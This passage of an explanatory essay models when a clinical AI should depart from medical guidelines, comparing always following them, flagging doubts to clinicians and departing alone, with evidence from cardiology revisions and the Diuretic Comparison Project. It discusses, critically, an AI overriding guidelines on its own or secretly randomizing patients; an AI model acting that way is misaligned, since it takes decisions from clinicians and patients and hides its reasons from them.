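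They could instead let developers sell first and monitor patients' records afterwards. This would be cheaper, but it would bring back the confounding that made SEP-1 look lifesaving.

In the United States, the 2016 exemption is another obstacle, because the FDA can't demand outcome data for software that isn't legally a device. Congress could change the law. After giving notice and taking comments, the health secretary can also remove the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but that power seems better suited to individual dangerous products than to a general requirement.

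These objections are weaker for software that affects one important decision in high-risk patients. The trial of ECG alerts and the larger insulin trial each gave informative results on mortality with fewer than 16,000 patients. Regulators could reasonably require outcome trials for such software without requiring them for every program that looks up a guideline.

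## A decision model: when departing from a guideline pays

Trials of patient outcomes take years. In the meantime, developers have to decide what an AI system should do when it has some reason to doubt a guideline. Departing from the guideline helps patients if the doubt is justified and harms them if it isn't. A simple model shows how often recommendations would have to be wrong for departing from them to do more good than harm.

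### The threshold

The model has five quantities:

- q is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, meaning that patients would do better with an available alternative;
- s is the chance that the AI spots a wrong recommendation;
- f is the chance that it rejects a right one;
- H is the gain to the patient from a correct departure;
- B is the loss from a mistaken departure.

Take an AI that always follows the guideline as the baseline. An AI that departs whenever it objects will gain H in a share qs of cases and lose B in a share (1 − q)f. Compared with the baseline, its average gain is:

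qsH − (1 − q)fB

This is positive when qsH is greater than (1 − q)fB. Adding qfB to both sides and dividing by sH + fB shows that departing pays when:

q > fB / (sH + fB)

Suppose that the AI spots half of the wrong recommendations (s = 0.5) and rejects a tenth of the right ones (f = 0.1), and that a mistaken departure does as much harm as a correct one does good (H = B). The threshold is then 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 16.7%. If 20 of 120 recommendations are wrong, the AI correctly departs from 10 of those 20 and mistakenly departs from 10 of the other 100, so the harm and benefit cancel out.

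When H equals B, the AI should depart from the guideline only if more than half of its objections are right. This AI is five times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but most of its objections could still be mistaken because right recommendations are so much more common.

### What the cardiology figures suggest

Nobody knows q. A rough substitute is the share of strong recommendations that cardiology panels did not retain at the next revision. This share can be calculated from the retention rates in the American College of Cardiology's summary of Neuman and colleagues' study. The table applies the example to 1,000 recommendations at each level of evidence.

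| Evidence behind the recommendation | Not retained (used as q) | Correct departures | Mistaken departures | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple randomized trials | 9.5% | 48 | 91 | −43 |
| One trial or observational data | 19.0% | 95 | 81 | +14 |
| Opinion | 26.3% | 132 | 74 | +58 |

On these figures, the AI should follow recommendations backed by multiple trials even when it objects, because only about a third of those objections would be right. It should depart from other recommendations when it objects to them.

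However, the values of s and f are invented, and the share of recommendations not retained overstates the share that were wrong, because panels drop some for reasons other than doubt. A panel that downgrades "should" to "may" also hasn't concluded that patients would do better without the treatment.

### How easily the answer flips

Modest changes to the invented numbers can reverse the advice.

| Change to the example | Threshold | Where departing pays |
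|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | One trial or observational data; opinion |
| f = 0.05 | 9.1% | Everywhere, though barely with multiple trials |
| f = 0.15 | 23.1% | Opinion only |
| f = 0.2 | 28.6% | Nowhere |
| s = 0.25 | 28.6% | Nowhere |
| B is three times H | 37.5% | Nowhere |
| H is three times B | 6.3% | Everywhere |

The row in which B is three times H may be closer to real medicine than the original example, because many reversed treatments turn out to be useless rather than harmful. Leaving out a useless drug spares the patient side effects and expense, but the patient could die if the drug left out was effective.

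The choice of substitute for q matters just as much. Across all levels of evidence, panels failed to retain 20.0% of the recommendations, which is above the original threshold, but they downgraded or reversed only 9.2%, which is well below it. If downgrades and reversals made up the same share (46%) of the recommendations not retained at every level of evidence, q would be about 4% with multiple trials, 9% with one trial or observational data and 12% with opinion, and departing wouldn't do more good than harm at any level. If only the two outright reversals count as errors, an AI that spots half of them would have to reject fewer than about one in 600 correct recommendations to do more good than harm.

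The true q could also be higher than any of these figures, because panels retain some wrong recommendations that nobody has tested.

### Why s and f are hard to measure in advance

To measure s, researchers need recommendations they know are wrong, and they usually find that out only after a trial. They could record an AI's objections and compare them with the next edition of the guideline, but the estimate would be rough because panels drop few recommendations in a single revision. If a panel dropped nine of 100 recommendations and the AI had objected to five of those nine, the estimate of s would be 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 86%.

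Another problem is that researchers would tend to overestimate f, because an objection looks like a mistake if the panel retains the recommendation, even if it did so only because no trial had tested it. Measuring f on practices already in trials would give clearer answers, but researchers tend to test practices they doubt, so an AI's record on those might not carry over to the rest of a guideline.

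*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, by Knauer, Greß and colleagues, reports the closest evidence. The study asked language models to predict an update to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, before the update was published. The predictions were 36.7% to 40% accurate, although the trial data behind the update were already public. The models were much better at narrow tasks that someone could check, such as extracting data from trials and finding errors. These percentages are not estimates of s, because predicting what a panel will write is different from knowing which recommendations are wrong, but they are a reason not to assume that s is high.

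### The same mistake in every hospital

The model adds up average gains and losses but does not account for whether many hospitals make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 hospitals decide independently whether to follow a correct recommendation, and each has a 10% chance of rejecting it. About 10 will reject it, and the chance that more than 20 will is below one in 1,000. If all 100 instead rely on the same AI, which also has a 10% chance of rejecting it, there is a 10% chance that all of them reject it. The average is 10 hospitals in both cases, but the shared AI's mistake could affect every patient and leave no hospital with a different enough practice to reveal it by comparison.

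Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool to which more than 950,000 American clinicians submitted over 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. About 52% of the queries, or roughly 140 million, concerned a decision about a specific patient. The study didn't assess whether the answers were right or how they affected care, so it shows only how far an error could spread.

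Shared errors are only partly an argument for following guidelines, because an AI that always follows them will spread a panel's mistakes just as widely, including to patients whose doctors would otherwise have ignored the guideline. But the operator of a shared system can correct an error everywhere at once, which is much faster than persuading thousands of doctors one by one.

### What doctors who ignored a guideline made possible

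Uniform advice would also remove some of the variation that medicine learns from. Chlorthalidone and hydrochlorothiazide are diuretics ("water pills") that doctors have prescribed for high blood pressure for more than 50 years. According to a press release from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA, 2022), guidelines described chlorthalidone as possibly more effective, but without direct evidence. Most doctors prescribed hydrochlorothiazide anyway. In 2020, about 11.5 million Medicare patients received it, while 1.5 million received chlorthalidone.

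Because doctors disagreed about which drug to prescribe, researchers could compare the two. *Comparison of Cardiovascular and Safety Outcomes of Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide* used the records of 36,918 patients on chlorthalidone and 693,337 on hydrochlorothiazide. It found no significant difference in how well the drugs prevented cardiovascular problems, but low potassium was much more common with chlorthalidone (hazard ratio 2.72, 95% confidence interval 2.38 to 3.12). If software had persuaded every doctor to prescribe the drug that guidelines preferred, few patients would have been on the other drug for comparison.

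Such comparisons are still open to confounding. *Comparison of Clinical Outcomes and Safety Associated With Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide* (Edwards, Hundemer and colleagues, 2021), a study of 12,722 older adults, linked chlorthalidone to more cardiovascular events and a greater risk of losing kidney function. A randomized trial later found no clear difference in either. An AI that had learned from the cohort would have been right to question the guideline's preference for chlorthalidone, but partly because of harms that the trial did not confirm.

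### Whose gains and losses count

H and B are fixed in the model, but they depend on what a patient cares about. Hormone therapy after menopause reduced hip fractures and raised the risk of breast cancer, and two well-informed women could weigh those effects differently. If a woman declines a recommended treatment for such a reason, neither her decision nor the recommendation is wrong.

They also depend on whose interests the system serves. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) includes an example from Isaac Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist who chairs Harvard's Department of Biomedical Informatics and edits the journal *NEJM AI*. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone for a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause when the prompt asked for a pediatric endocrinologist's view, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing treatment when the prompt asked for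 the view of a health insurer's representative.

Kohane's example shows a problem with any system that departs from guidelines on its own, because a hospital could mistake a judgment about cost for a judgment about evidence. Guidelines contain value judgments too, but panels publish theirs, and anyone can dispute them. Developers who let a system depart from guidelines should therefore have it report which outcomes it optimizes and how much weight each one gets.

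### Following, flagging and departing

The case for an AI that always follows guidelines is strongest where ordinary care falls well short of them. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Kenyan clinicians' answers to written cases scored an average of 2.86 for agreement with guidelines, while the language models scored between 4.25 and 4.72. The models also scored higher on avoiding harm. For patients in such clinics, guideline-based advice should be judged against the care they get now, not against a perfect adviser.

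The threshold formula supports this view. If busy clinicians miss recommended treatments more or less at random, they are as likely to skip a right recommendation as a wrong one, so s equals f. With H equal to B, the threshold is then 50%. More than half of all recommendations would have to be wrong for patients to do better with haphazard departures than with an AI that always followed the guideline.

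Bond (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI in Evidence*, argues for building human expertise into every stage of producing an AI's answer. Bond works for Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference material written by experts, but the argument has merit for buyers too, because a doctor can trace such an answer to its source and check it.

However, advice can match a guideline and still be bad, as Penda's AI tool showed. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* describes a review of 20 cases in which a language model recommended breathing support. The advice was consistent with the guidelines in 95% of cases, but critical care physicians agreed with it in only 65%. They found clinically important information missing in six cases and an error in the explanation in three.

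A second policy is to follow the guideline but state how certain the evidence is. OpenEvidence introduced a feature like this, EvidenceGrade, in July 2026. According to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), the feature adapts the GRADE system to rate evidence while the doctor reads the answer, including on questions that no expert panel has appraised. The ratings run from A (strong) to D (minimal).

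Ratings like these could give doctors a rough idea of q. In the cardiology figures, recommendations based on opinion were almost three times as likely to be lost as those based on multiple trials. But a rating doesn't show which weakly supported recommendations are wrong, and it would have given doctors no reason to doubt beta-blockers after a heart attack, which had top-grade evidence. Doctors also have to be able to trust the software's ratings, particularly where they have no panel's grade to check them against.

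A third policy is for the AI to show the recommendation, flag its doubt and leave the decision to the clinician, who can reject a mistaken objection. If clinicians accept 80% of the AI's correct objections and 30% of its mistaken ones, the effective value of s falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and that of f from 0.1 to 0.03, which lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 7.0%. The table compares the policies per 1,000 recommendations, again using non-retention for q and counting each correct departure as +1 and each mistaken one as −1.

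| Policy | Multiple trials | One trial or observational data | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag doubt to the clinician | +11 | +52 | +83 |
| Depart alone | −43 | +14 | +58 |

With these numbers, flagging beats departing alone unless more than 41% of recommendations are wrong. This result assumes that clinicians can tell good objections from bad ones. If they accepted both kinds equally often, the threshold would be 16.7% again, and flagging would only reduce the size of the gains and losses. Clinicians might also stop reading the flags, because in the example the AI would raise about 140 objections per 1,000 recommendations backed by multiple trials, and roughly two thirds would be mistaken.

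Clinicians do have some information that the AI lacks. In an About Digital Health interview, *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (2026), Kohane pointed out that AI misses cues from a patient's posture and body language. These cues help a doctor judge whether a treatment suits a patient, but do little to show whether the trials behind a recommendation still apply. A useful flag should therefore include the evidence, such as the 2025 pooled analysis of beta-blockers.

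The hardest policy to justify is letting a system depart from a guideline on its own. Husain notes that guideline developers still need criteria for when a prediction about an individual should override a recommendation for a population, and suggests combining the two under clear rules. The threshold could be one such rule, but nobody can apply it with confidence until someone has measured s and f. Legal risk is another reason for a system to flag a recommendation as doubtful rather than silently depart from it.

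### Guidelines that never stop updating

Some people would rather fix the guidelines than teach AI systems to depart from them. In a "living" guideline, researchers keep searching for new trials, and the panel revises a recommendation whenever the evidence changes enough instead of waiting for the next edition. Forsythe (2026) makes the case for living evidence in oncology, where the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology alone featured more than 7,000 studies. The opinion piece, *Oncology needs living evidence, not more AI summaries*, argues that AI should maintain the evidence continuously rather than just search it faster, and that qualified experts should govern the tools that do so.

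In *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation*, Chehab, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could screen new papers, extract their results, assess the risk of bias and draft guideline updates, while the panel decides what to accept. In one project, a language model proposed 22 questions for a guideline to answer. The panel hadn't thought of 11 of them, and gave priority to four of those 11. In another, a team with AI tools finished a systematic review in 61 person-hours, though the team didn't have people check the precision of each step.

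The paper praises some tools with a weak record, such as Watson for Oncology, which it cites as an example of personalized care. But the division of labor it proposes fits Knauer and colleagues' results, in which models extracted data well and predicted the finished guideline poorly.

Updating guidelines faster could remove much of the reason for an AI to depart from them. Suppose that 20 of a guideline's 100 recommendations are wrong, that published trials already contradict eight of them, and that nobody has tested the other 12. If the panel promptly corrects the eight, q falls from 20% to 12%, which is below the threshold in the original example. The remaining errors would also be harder for an AI to spot, because no trial would have contradicted them, so s would probably fall and the threshold would rise.

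A living guideline has its own risks. A panel that reacted to every new result might have changed its advice on beta-blockers more than once between 2024 and 2025. Continuous updating also can't correct the 12 untested recommendations until someone tests them in trials.

### Trials inside ordinary care

An embedded trial is a randomized trial run within routine care, using the clinic's own staff and records. It suits questions where guidelines accept more than one option and the evidence for choosing between them is weak. An AI could randomize between such options without identifying which is better, so s and f would not matter.

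The Diuretic Comparison Project, which compared the two water pills, shows how this can work. Ishani, Hau and colleagues (2024), in *Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide and Kidney Outcomes in Patients With Hypertension*, describe the procedure at 72 VA health care systems:

1. Researchers asked primary care doctors for their consent through the electronic health record.
2. Software searched the records of each consenting doctor's patients for people aged 65 or older who took hydrochlorothiazide and whose latest systolic blood pressure was at least 120.
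3. The researchers mailed information to these patients and asked for their consent by telephone, and nurses checked their records.
4. A central system randomly assigned each patient to stay on hydrochlorothiazide or switch to a comparable dose of chlorthalidone, and the local pharmacy filled the prescription as usual.
5. The patients' own doctors managed their care from then on, with no extra visits. The researchers collected the outcomes from existing records.

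The *Diuretic Comparison Project* (American College of Cardiology, 2022) randomized 13,523 patients to chlorthalidone or hydrochlorothiazide. Over a median of 2.4 years, 10.4% of the chlorthalidone group and 10.0% of the hydrochlorothiazide group had a major cardiovascular event or died of a cause other than cancer (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.16). Low potassium was more common with chlorthalidone (6.0% against 4.4%). Ishani and colleagues later found no clear difference in kidney disease either (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.81 to 1.08).

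So the preference for chlorthalidone had no clear benefit for these patients, though the trial doesn't settle the question for all patients. The doses were low, 97% of the patients were men, and doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was taking. Everyone had already been taking hydrochlorothiazide, which a discussant quoted by MDedge thought may have biased the results in that drug's favor. Of the patients assigned chlorthalidone, 15.5% switched back, which would make any real difference harder to detect. Patients with an earlier heart attack or stroke did better on chlorthalidone (hazard ratio 0.73, 0.57 to 0.94), but this subgroup result may be due to chance.

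The same discussant said that industry would never have run this trial, since both drugs are old and cheap. The accompanying editorial's author, quoted by The Hospitalist, thought the trial's main effect might be as a model for similar trials.

The project's software found suitable patients but did not advise anyone. An AI system could also identify questions where the evidence is weak and invite the doctor and patient to join a trial when the choice comes up. Practice within each hospital would then still vary somewhat, and treatments would be assigned at random rather than by the doctor's impression of the patient.

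Ferguson, Leatherman and colleagues (2023), in *Practical issues in pragmatic trials*, credit much of the project's success to the VA's uniform electronic record and expect such trials to be harder in other health systems. The trial also ran for six years, about as long as a cardiology panel takes to revise a guideline.

### Consent to randomization

Supporters of embedded trials can argue that randomizing between two accepted options adds little risk. A patient with high blood pressure would have received one of the two pills anyway, often because of the doctor's habit. An ethics board judged the Diuretic Comparison Project to be minimal risk and decided that the treating doctors were not engaged in research. Ferguson and colleagues say this gave the team the flexibility it needed. If every patient must sign a long form, many useful trials will never happen.

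The main objection to random assignment is that patients expect a doctor to choose their treatment, and randomization replaces that choice even when both options are respectable. The options can also differ in ways that matter to patients, such as side effects, or in ways nobody expected.

This happened in SUPPORT, an American trial that randomized 1,316 extremely premature infants to a lower or higher oxygen target, both within the range doctors already used. The results, published in 2010, showed that 19.9% of infants in the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher group, while severe eye disease was more common among survivors in the higher group. In 2013 the federal office that protects research participants criticized the consent forms for not adequately explaining these risks to parents. Many researchers and ethicists defended the trial, partly because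 both targets were standard care. But the fact that doctors used both targets didn't mean they were equally safe.

An AI that randomized patients without telling anyone would be much harder to defend than either trial. The doctor would mistake a random assignment for a recommendation, and so could not tell the patient the real reason for the choice. The Diuretic Comparison Project asked every patient for consent by telephone and still exceeded its recruitment goal, so this is feasible at that scale. A short conversation also lets patients who care strongly about one of the outcomes choose their own treatment instead of joining the trial.
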